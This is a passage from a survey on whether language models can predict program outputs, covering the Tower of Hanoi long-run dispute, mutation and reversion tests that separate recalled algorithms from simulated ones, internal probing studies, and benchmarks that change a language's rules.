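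*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found a similar problem in a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A small experiment used 12 programs with difficult long runs and gave the model a rule about each, such as a formula that links one pass of a loop to the next. Without the rules, the model got 24 of 36 answers right. With them, it got 26 right when it replied with only the output, and 24 when it also explained its answer. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in doing arithmetic, tracking values or copying numbers.

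### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long runs began in June 2025, when Apple researchers reported that reasoning models fail completely on large puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. This short program prints a solution:

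```python
def hanoi(n, a, b, c):        # move n disks from peg a to peg c
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, a, c, b) # clear the smaller disks out of the way
        print(n, a, c)        # move disk n
        hanoi(n - 1, b, a, c) # put the smaller disks back on top
```

A model that has to list all the moves is in effect predicting this program's output. The solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

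With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and scored close to zero on larger puzzles. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included an algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had limited ability to carry out exact computations and had not learned to solve such problems in general.

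**Output limits.** Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test measured how much models could or would write. Some models cut their lists short with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long". The model Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, which became widely known. Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder.

The numbers don't support a hard limit as the main cause. In the revised comment, Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. At that rate, a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000, yet most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues instead that models stop on their own before reaching the limit.

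Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had made wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. Cutting a correct list short would not introduce a wrong move, so this is strong evidence against truncation as the whole explanation. Models could still be less accurate from the start when the answer will be long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, a difference that a constant error rate per move would produce only by chance.

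In later tests, output length was much less of a constraint. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a fixed number of moves at a time, then continue from the resulting position. The model still had difficulty at about eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude and DeepSeek models on puzzles of up to eight disks. The models failed on the larger puzzles even though no reply reached the length limit.

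Su and colleagues also let models make one move at a time and see the new position after each. The models did even worse this way, often returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. But they had to choose the moves themselves, so this version tests planning as well as execution. The researchers also ran each test only once.

**Impossible puzzles.** In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together. Lawsen was right that it has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study counted those cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but struggled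 with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of moves alone therefore doesn't predict difficulty well.

**Knowing the procedure and carrying it out.** Lawsen also asked several models to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore produce the algorithm, perhaps from memory, since Tower of Hanoi programs are very common, but the test didn't check whether they could carry it out by hand. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, questioned why anyone should judge a model without the code interpreter that chatbots normally have. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, much as a teacher may set an exam on integration without allowing software.

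Output prediction depends on whether the model can carry out the procedure. Raju and Netrapalli gave models an explicit rule for which disk to move, based on the move's number in binary. They shuffled the disks' labels so that memorized solutions would not work, and varied how many moves the models had to list. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, following the curve for accumulating errors. They concluded that the models failed because they made too many small errors, not because they failed to reason. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "reasoning" means, because Shojaee and colleagues count reliable execution as part of it.

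*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) described a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call handled a single step, several calls voted on the result, and the system discarded replies that looked unreliable. Without such corrections, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million steps to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. The system worked much like an interpreter, with software keeping the state between steps and the model predicting only the next step.

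Voting works only if the model is usually right at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured the error rate at each step when the prompt included the strategy. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step. If errors are independent, a majority of three votes would be wrong less than 2% of the time at any step.

In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, where two rows of pieces have to change places, most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time at a few. Extra votes at such a step only make the wrong answer more likely to win. The hard steps differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't seem to explain them.

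Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead from several nearby positions and combining the predictions. With one isolated call per step, the largest puzzles o4-mini could solve had 11 pieces on each side, which take 143 moves. With the new method, it solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves.

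## Recalling a familiar algorithm or simulating an altered one

A model can also fail on a short run without making an arithmetic error, if it recalls the output of a well-known algorithm that the code only resembles. Recall and simulation give the same answer on the standard algorithm but different answers after a mutation, a small edit that changes what the program does but hardly changes how it looks.

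### One changed comparison

Bubble sort puts a list in order by comparing neighboring items and swapping those that are in the wrong order. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, tested models on this algorithm, which can be written as follows:

```python
def f(items):
    last = len(items) - 1
    while last > 0:
        for k in range(0, last):
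            left, right = items[k], items[k+1]
            if left > right:                        # in the wrong order?
                items[k], items[k+1] = right, left  # then swap them
        last -= 1                                   # next pass is shorter
    return items
```

If someone replaces `>` with `<`, the function swaps two neighbors when the first is smaller, not when it is larger. Here are both versions on the list [3, 1, 2]:

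| Step | Original, with `>` | Mutated, with `<` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [3, 1, 2] | [3, 1, 2] |
| First pass, first pair | 3 > 1, so swap: [1, 3, 2] | 3 is not < 1: [3, 1, 2] |
| First pass, second pair | 3 > 2, so swap: [1, 2, 3] | 1 < 2, so swap: [3, 2, 1] |
| Second pass, first pair | 1 is not > 2: [1, 2, 3] | 3 is not < 2: [3, 2, 1] |

A model that simulates the mutated function answers [3, 2, 1]. A model that recalls what bubble sort does answers [1, 2, 3].

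Some edits don't separate recall from simulation. Replacing `>` with `>=` only adds swaps of equal numbers, so the output stays the same. The answer [3, 2, 1] doesn't prove simulation either, because a model could recognize from the `<` that the function sorts from largest to smallest, which is also a familiar algorithm. If the inner loop starts at position 1 instead of 0, the function sorts everything except the first item, so it returns [3, 1, 2] unchanged. A model is much less likely to know this behavior from its training data.

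### How the reversion test works

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, applied this idea to three sets of Python programs:

- **Common list functions.** GPT-4o suggested 100 standard operations on lists, such as merging and slicing. It then wrote the code for these and for twelve sorting and search algorithms. Each of the 112 functions has three inputs, whose lists contain only a few items.
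- **Randomly sampled programs.** Software combined simple list operations at random into 100 functions of 4 to 24 lines. Their names, such as `f1` and `v2`, reveal nothing, and the functions serve no purpose. Each has three inputs, made up of lists of three to five numbers from 0 to 5.
- **Contest solutions.** These are programs of 100 to 800 characters that people submitted to contests on the site LeetCode. The set has 184 problems from May to August 2023, before the knowledge cutoffs of all the models, and 190 from August 2024 to January 2025.

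The researchers' software mutated a program by trying every possible one-step change to an arithmetic operator, a comparison, an `and` or `or`, a keyword such as `continue`, or a number. It discarded mutants that crashed on the chosen input or gave the same output as the original. From the rest, it chose the mutant whose executed lines most closely matched the original's. Without this last step, the chosen mutant might return on its second line and be far easier to predict than the original.

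One of the list functions copies part of a list. Given the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50], a start of 2 and an end of 5, it returns [30, 40, 50]. Its mutant checks `i > start` instead of `i >= start`, so it returns [40, 50].

A reversion occurs when a model is shown a mutated program and answers with the original program's output. The two outputs always differ, so a reversion is always an error. Yang and colleagues excluded programs that return True or False when they calculated reversion, because any wrong answer would match the other version's output. They also counted the opposite error, in which a model sees the original program and gives the mutated program's output, as a baseline for how often a wrong answer matches the other version's output by chance.

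The researchers told the models to execute each program exactly as written, even if it was incorrect. Otherwise a model could reasonably treat the mutation as a typo and report the output the programmer probably intended. All the models could reason before answering. The older ones received a worked example and an instruction to go step by step.

### Familiar functions and random ones

Yang and colleagues tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025, and collected five answers per problem. These are the results of six models on the common list functions:

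| Model | Released | Original correct | Mutant correct | Reversion on mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | November 2023 | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% |

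DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave the original program's output for more than half of the mutants, but when given an original, it gave the mutant's output only 2.3% of the time. Random misreadings of single characters would have caused errors in both directions, but in almost all of these errors the model gave the familiar program's output.

The effect of program length also fits recall. Accuracy on the original functions stayed high at every length, but accuracy on the mutants fell as the functions got longer. A model that simulated both versions should have done worse on long originals too. For functions of about 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 80 points lower on the mutants than on the originals, and its reversion rate was 77%.

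The results on randomly sampled programs show that mutation alone doesn't make a program's output harder to predict. DeepSeek-Coder-33B got 45.8% of these originals and 45.5% of their mutants right, GPT-4o got 91.3% and 93.5%, and o3-mini got 98.7% and 98.5%. No model reverted on more than 7.6% of the mutants. The original programs are as unfamiliar to the models as the mutants are, so the models have no familiar output to recall.

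GPT-4o did better on mutated random programs (93.5%) than on mutated common functions (80.1%), even though the common functions have readable code and meaningful names. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a similar gap (87.2% and 73.4%). Knowing the standard version seems to have hurt these models more than the readable code helped them. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only rough.

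### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

The contest solutions make it possible to check whether a model does better on programs it could have seen in training. The table gives the percentage correct for originals and mutants, and the reversion rate on mutants:

| Model | Original, before | Mutant, before | Reversion, before | Original, after | Mutant, after | Reversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
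| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.8 | 24.0 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 18.3 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 77.9 | 12.2 | 89.4 | 79.6 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 3.6 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 12 points lower on originals from after the cutoff. Harder problems probably don't explain the drop, because they should also have lowered its score on the mutants, which rose slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that memorization probably accounted for part of the older models' earlier scores.

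Some of the reversions are probably coincidences. In one contest problem, a function chooses the most profitable set of offers that don't overlap, and its mutant changes `y += 1` to `y -= 1`. The correct outputs are 3 for the original and 4 for the mutant, so a model could easily give one instead of the other by an ordinary mistake. When shown the originals, DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave the mutant's output 10.6% of the time on problems from before the cutoff and 12.8% of the time on later ones. Its reversion rate on mutants was 19 points above this baseline for the earlier problems, but only 3 points above it for the later ones. For GPT-4o, the difference shrank from 11 points to 5.

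GPT-4o still scored almost 10 points lower on mutants than on originals for programs from after its training cutoff, which it could not have seen. Yang and colleagues suggest that programmers keep writing the same kinds of loops and checks, so a model can wrongly complete a familiar pattern even in a new program.

The reasoning models had little trouble with any of this, but every program was short, and even the contest solutions used no more than 1,000 bytecode instructions. No reversion test of newer models appears to have been published, and scores on other tests are a poor substitute. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) found that GPT-5.2's score on CRUXEval functions fell from 99% to 80% when the inputs changed. But it fell to 76% on the original inputs when only the prompt changed, so the first drop may not be due to recall.

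### Letting the model choose

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues showed models the original and the mutant side by side, labeled A and B. The models had to choose the program they were more confident about and predict its output. The instructions didn't mention mutations, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

With the common list functions, GPT-4o chose the original 98.1% of the time and o3-mini 97.4%. With the random programs, the figures were 54.9% and 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. o3-mini chose the original 89.4% of the time for contest solutions from before the cutoff and 85.0% for those from after it.

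Most of the older models had similar preferences, but their results are less reliable because their prompt could have taught them to prefer familiar code. It included a worked example in which one of two programs was chosen because it looked like a standard Python function. GPT-4o and the reasoning models received no such example.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rarely chose a mutated list function. When it did, it was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 73.4% when it had no choice. It may have chosen some of these mutants because it mistook them for the standard version. However, the 40.0% is based on only about 20 answers.

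The model o3-mini almost always preferred the standard version, so it could evidently tell familiar code from altered code. Yet it predicted the altered code's output almost perfectly when it had to. Recognizing an algorithm therefore doesn't force a model to answer by recall.

### Older models on sorting routines

La Malfa and colleagues studied the same problem with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

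In one experiment, the models had to simulate eight sorting algorithms on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. GPT-3.5-Turbo did well on common algorithms such as insertion sort. With less common ones, it wrote out the expected kind of steps but often reached a wrong result, even on short lists. Its accuracy depended only weakly on the length of the list or the amount of work the algorithm required.

On lists of 40 numbers, GPT-3.5-Turbo was accurate, but its replies were much shorter than those for smaller lists. It had stopped following the routine and just wrote out the sorted list. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime". GPT-4 did not do this on long lists.

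Some wrong answers also look as if the model was writing a plausible sorted list. In one case, the input to a bubble sort contained the number 58 four times, but the answer had it only three times. Bubble sort only swaps items, so no correct step could have removed one.

A right answer in this experiment can't show whether the model followed the code, because every correct sorting routine returns the same list. The comparison between algorithms is also unreliable, since some of the published programs are identical. The recursive "insertion sort" has the same code as the recursive "selection sort", and the iterative "selection sort" has the same code as the iterative "bubble sort".

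A second experiment avoided the first problem by pairing five classic algorithms with altered versions. One function adds the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, and its altered version adds the even ones and subtracts the odd ones. For *n* = 5, the first returns 10 and the second returns 2. Another pair is ascending and descending bubble sort. The researchers removed function names that revealed what the code did and used the code that appeared most often on the code-sharing site GitHub.

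All three models were accurate on the classic algorithms and much less accurate on the altered ones. Telling the models to simulate the program instruction by instruction and report its trace helped only slightly. In one pair, the classic program tests whether *n* is prime and the altered one tests whether *n* + 1 is prime. Both return only True or False, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model recalled the classic version.

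Skipping steps didn't always reduce accuracy. On programs with deeply nested loops, GPT-4 wrote less than Llama-3-70B and was right more often. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching, but GPT-4 could also have used valid shortcuts.

Newer models can also fail to follow a requested procedure. *AlgBench* (2026) classifies the errors of reasoning models, and two of its categories are using a formula instead of the requested procedure and refusing to carry out the procedure's detailed steps.

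### Recognizing an algorithm and checking the code

Good programmers often predict a program's output by recognizing the algorithm and then checking the code. Given bubble sort and a list of 40 numbers, few people would work through all 780 comparisons. Most would recognize the algorithm, check that the comparison and loop limits are right, and write down the sorted list. The check makes this a valid shortcut, and giving the same answer without it would be recall.

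Mutations test whether the model checked the code and detected the change, but they reveal much less about what it did next. After detecting the `<` in a bubble sort, a model could work through every swap, or it could infer that the function sorts in descending order and write [3, 2, 1] at once. Both methods use the altered code and give the right answer.

A reversion is also ambiguous, because the model would answer [1, 2, 3] whether it simulated nothing or traced the whole run with `>` where the program has `<`. The strong one-way pattern in DeepSeek-Coder-33B's errors shows that familiarity influenced the answer, but not at what point.

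If a model's accuracy falls steadily as program runs get longer, it is more likely to be working through the program step by step. If its reply is too short to contain the steps, it must have skipped them or done them internally. Written reasoning often shows where a model misread a line, but it is not a full record of how the model found its answer, since models such as CodeThinker sometimes reach the right output after writing a wrong step.

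Models that write code also fall back on familiar algorithms. *AlgoBench* (2026) changes the constraints of programming problems so that the usual algorithm no longer works. Five models' pass@1 scores fell by an average of 16.0%. Showing a model the most similar original problem could make it more likely to use the old algorithm by mistake. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of this error rose from 3.6% to 30.0%. Writing a program for a changed problem, like predicting the output of an altered algorithm, requires the model to notice that a familiar method no longer applies.

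### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can look for more direct evidence in a network's internal activity, mainly with two methods. The first is probing, in which they train a simple classifier to read a fact, such as a variable's value, from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The second is activation patching, in which they replace part of the activity with activity from a run on another input. If the output changes accordingly, that part of the network affects the answer.

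Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used patching on a small transformer that they had trained from scratch. Its 17-line programs contained only assignments, and the last line asked for the value of one variable. Shortened to four lines, one of them reads:

```text
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8. The programs in the study also contained assignments that didn't affect the answer. Wu and colleagues ran the network on a copy of each program with a different number in place of the 8, then patched activity from that run into the original run. Patching changed the answer at places that followed the chain of assignments, from the number to `b`, then `q`, then the question about `z`. This is good evidence that the network tracked the variables.

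Early in training, the network mostly answered with the number on the first or second line, which was right 56% of the time because longer chains tend to start near the top. It later learned to follow chains and reached more than 99.9% accuracy, but it kept the earlier rule. When the answer to a longer chain was on line 1, the network moved the number straight to the end of the program without passing it through the variables in between. The network thus used a rule about typical programs when that rule worked and tracked the variables when it didn't, so a model need not rely on only one method.

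A language model can also track state without following the order of the program. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow rearrangements of objects. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, the number of states a probe could read would grow steadily from layer to layer. If it merged neighboring rearrangements in pairs, that number would roughly double with each layer. Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern and no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

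Some of the models first determined whether the whole sequence amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible final orders. Repeated training runs of the same model could produce a method with or without this step. Both methods calculate the answer from the given sequence without passing through the states in order, so they are closer to shortcuts than to recall or simulation. The task involved rearrangements rather than code.

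*Thinking Machines* (2025) is more skeptical, arguing that models have no genuine internal simulation of a program. It attributes their apparent grasp of program state to statistical regularities in code, and says this grasp breaks down when a program departs from familiar templates. But a network can learn from such regularities and still learn to track state, as Wu and colleagues' network did. The predicted breakdown fits DeepSeek-Coder-33B's results on mutated list functions, but not o3-mini's.

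*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns that researchers often use patching to measure the effect of one component, then reuse that number to explain a larger circuit. Patching a single component cannot, in general, justify this. Wu and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than one based on a single measurement because it rests on a consistent pattern across many positions and layers, but it concerns a network with only 37.8 million parameters.

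Studies of larger models have found that a network can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models on short Python programs with single-digit answers, which the models had to give directly. The researchers used a probe at each layer to test whether the answer was present. They also inserted the layer's activity into a prompt without the code and ran the remaining layers, to test whether the model could use that information.

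In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the right answer was readable an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it. Sometimes the model reached a usable answer and then lost it, and the share of runs where this happened rose from 25.4% to 47.5% as programs went from two arithmetic steps to four. Copying the earlier activity into a later layer restored the right answer in almost half of these runs. When function calls were nested three levels deep instead of one, the answer was usually still readable, but in most runs it never became usable.

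A probe can easily be right at one layer by luck, since there are only ten possible digits. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, requiring correct readings at two or three layers in a row, and the main findings held. Their results show that a wrong prediction need not come from recall, but they can't show how often it does, because the programs were not familiar algorithms with a standard output to recall.

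*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a mutation test inside a model. It studies the roles that variables play, such as counting steps, adding up values or keeping the best value found so far. If a loop contains the lines `if x < best:` and `best = x`, the variable `best` holds the smallest value so far. Removing the `if` barely changes how the code looks, but it changes the variable's role, because `best` then holds only the latest value.

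Probes on five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters could recognize these roles. The researchers then edited programs so that a variable lost its role, and checked whether the probe scored the original higher than the edited version. It did for 81% to 88% of the pairs, compared with 75% for a simple classifier that used only the text of the code, so the models' internal activity responded to the edits. But when the probe was used to classify whether the role was present, it still detected the old role in 68% to 71% of the edited programs.

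This resembles reversion, in which the model still treats the altered program as the familiar one. It could also be a fault of the probe, whose cutoff for a positive answer was set using other examples. It is also unclear whether the models use this information. Vasson and colleagues pushed the internal activity of some Gemma models toward a particular role while the models wrote code. This often changed the roles in the resulting programs, but it also frequently broke them. When only changes that left a program passing its tests were counted, these pushes did not clearly outperform pushes in random directions overall.

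## Following unfamiliar language rules

The mutated programs in Yang and colleagues' tests were unusual, but they were still written in Python, and every symbol kept its usual meaning. Other tests use familiar-looking programs but change the rules of the language. The model receives a description of the new rules and has to apply them even where they contradict what it learned in training. Most of the 2024 and 2025 models tested this way did very badly, although Gemini 2.5 Pro handled short programs almost perfectly.

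### When plus means minus

Take a small program in a language that looks like C:

```c
int x;
int y;
x = 7;
y = (x + 2);
y = (y * 5);
```

Now suppose that the rules of this language exchange plus with minus and times with divide:

| Line | Ordinary rules | Exchanged rules |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 7` | x is 7 | x is 7 |
| `y = (x + 2)` | y is 9 | y is 5 |
| `y = (y * 5)` | y is 45 | y is 1 |

The correct final value of `y` is 1, while a model that uses the usual meanings of plus and times answers 45. A model can also answer correctly by accident if it applies the new meaning of times but the usual meaning of plus. It then gets 9 on the second-to-last line and divides 9 by 5, which gives 1 because the language has only whole numbers and division drops the remainder.

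Real code can contain such changes too. Thimmaiah and colleagues show a Python class for which 10 + 3 gives 7.

An early test of this kind, from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), described a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. If `items` is [4, 7, 9], then `items[1]` is 7 in Python but 4 in this language. GPT-4 and other models of the time predicted outputs less accurately under this rule than in ordinary Python. Those models are long out of date, but later tests use the same idea with many more rules.

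### A small language with its rules in the prompt

Thimmaiah and colleagues presented the most thorough of these tests, PLSemanticsBench, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its programs use a small part of C, with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else, while loops and a few commands for leaving a loop or stopping the program. The prompt contains the program, the language's grammar and a complete set of formal rules for running the program. It also includes instructions to act as an interpreter, use only these rules and assume they are correct.

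The researchers wrote the rules in two styles. The first has 78 rules, each covering one tiny step. For `y = (x + 2)`, there are separate rules for starting work on the right-hand side, looking up `x`, adding the two numbers and storing the result. The second style, which was developed for a tool called the K framework, needs 36 rules because it combines many of these steps.

They then changed the language in two ways. One version swaps the meanings of familiar operators, as in the example above. It also swaps less-than with greater-than, equal with not-equal, and "and" with "or". The other version replaces the operators and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. A model has no learned meanings to override for these new symbols, but it has to look up what each one means.

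The programs come from three sources:

| Source | Programs | Median lines | Median steps in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ solutions adapted by hand | 162 | 19 | 20 |
| Contest solutions translated by a language model | 165 | 106 | 180 |
| Random programs from a fuzzer | 165 | 794 | 190 |

A fuzzer is a tool that generates random but valid programs, usually to test compilers. The one used here produced long programs with many nested loops and conditions, most of which never execute. In the hand-adapted programs, the researchers replaced meaningful variable names with random strings so the names would not reveal what a program does.

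The main task is to predict the final value of every variable, which is close to ordinary output prediction. In another task, the model is given a single statement and the current state, and lists the rules needed to execute the statement. For example, if `n` is 100, a loop that begins `while (n <= 0)` takes six rules. They enter the loop, start evaluating its condition, move to the condition's left-hand side, look up `n`, evaluate `100 <= 0` as false, and leave the loop. In the last task, the model writes the full trace, with every rule applied and the state after each step.

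A model might also fail because it can't read formal notation. The researchers tested this by having the models match rules with descriptions in plain English, choosing from five options. Most models scored close to 100%, and the two weakest scored about 80% to 90% when they had to find the rule for a description.

### Final values under changed rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarize their results as an accuracy of up to 90% under ordinary rules, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 percentage points under changed rules and on harder programs. The detailed results include more extreme cases. These are the scores of six models on the hand-adapted programs, with the 78-rule style and written reasoning:

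| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Exchanged operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The other five models were GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two more models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. None scored above 6% with exchanged operators.

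Written reasoning helped only when the symbols had their usual meanings or no prior meaning. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 25% to 77% with ordinary rules and from 12% to 48% with new symbols. With exchanged operators, the score fell from 5% to 2%. The model could evidently follow a program step by step, but it applied the wrong meanings.

The style of the rules made a large difference. QwQ-32B scored 7% on exchanged operators with the 78 small rules but 71% with the 36 larger ones, while o3-mini scored 63% with the small rules and 41% with the larger ones. The programs and the exchanged meanings were the same in both cases, so a single score doesn't measure a fixed ability to follow new rules.

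The researchers tested three of the reasoning models on the harder programs. With the 78-rule style, they scored as follows:

| Model | Program source | Ordinary rules | Exchanged operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Translated | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random | 69% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | Translated | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | Random | 55% | 17% | 23% |
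| QwQ-32B | Translated | 82% | 4% | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | Random | 15% | 0% | 1% |

Exchanging the operators lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1 point on the short programs, but by 7 points on the translated ones and 30 on the random ones. So a model that follows new rules well in a 19-line program may not do so in a program of several hundred lines.

### Choosing rules and writing full traces

Changing the language lowered models' scores much less when they had to name the rules for a single statement than when they had to predict final values. With the 78-rule style, swapping the operators lowered no model's score by more than 9 points. QwQ-32B's score fell from 49% to 44%, while its accuracy on final values fell from 98% to 7%. With the 36-rule style, the largest drop was 28 points, for o3-mini.

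One reason may be that a model has to use the list of rules to name one, but can calculate a final value without it. The task is also much shorter, and the weaker models' scores were already low, so they had less room to drop.

Full traces were difficult under any rules. Only four of the eleven models got any of them completely right, even on the hand-adapted programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35%, with the 78-rule style in both versions of the changed language. It scored 32% with ordinary rules, so unfamiliar meanings did not cause its low scores. GPT-5 mini never scored above 20%, o3-mini never above 19%, and QwQ-32B never above 18%.

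Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted the final values of 99% of these programs but wrote a perfect trace for only about a third. It may still have worked through the steps to find the final values, because a trace counts as wrong if it omits or misnumbers a single rule, and a model can carry out a program correctly without keeping such a detailed record.

### Does the program run or fail?

Predicting full traces is so hard that we can learn little from a low score about where a model's understanding ends. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a simpler task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, presented at a workshop in October. The model only has to predict whether a program runs successfully or fails with an error and, if it fails, name the rule the program breaks.

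The researchers took 491 of the PLSemanticsBench programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. Including the originals, that makes 2,946 programs, of which one-sixth are valid, so a model that always predicted success would score about 17%.

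They tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek and Ministral 3 families. These are the results of the three best, using written reasoning and small-step rules:

| Model | Program source | Ordinary rules | Exchanged operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Adapted by hand | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Random | 90% | 57% | 57% |
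| Ministral 3 14B | Adapted by hand | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Random | 76% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Adapted by hand | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Random | 77% | 44% | 29% |

The DeepSeek model scored 71% here with exchanged operators, compared with 3% when it had to predict final values. The 71% is weak evidence that it followed the new rules, because most of the faults, such as a `break` outside a loop, have nothing to do with what the operators mean.

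Division by zero is the exception. In the version with exchanged operators, `*` means division, so the faulty line might be `a = (3045 * 0)`, which looks harmless. Marinov and colleagues found that models missed this fault more often than under ordinary rules. A model that missed every such line but got everything else right would score 83%, so these misses alone could account for much of the drop in the table.

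On the hand-adapted programs, new symbols lowered scores more overall than exchanged operators did, with median drops of 32 and 19 points. This is the opposite of the PLSemanticsBench results. The kind of faults in the programs probably explains much of the difference. To spot a misplaced `break` or `continue`, a model has to recognize the keyword, and the new symbols hide it. Models found these faults the hardest to identify in the new-symbol version. The weaker models also had the most trouble with new symbols, while the DeepSeek and Ministral models in the table lost less from them than from exchanged operators on the hand-adapted programs.

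Some wrong answers were nearly right. In one five-line program, the DeepSeek model correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so the researchers counted the answer as wrong. More often, models labeled a faulty program valid. The study included no closed models and none larger than 32 billion parameters, so its results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

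### Writing programs in obscure languages

Some real languages are almost as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric languages, which programmers design as jokes or experiments. The benchmark tests writing code, so its scores don't measure output prediction. But a model that writes a program without running it still has to work out what its own code will do.

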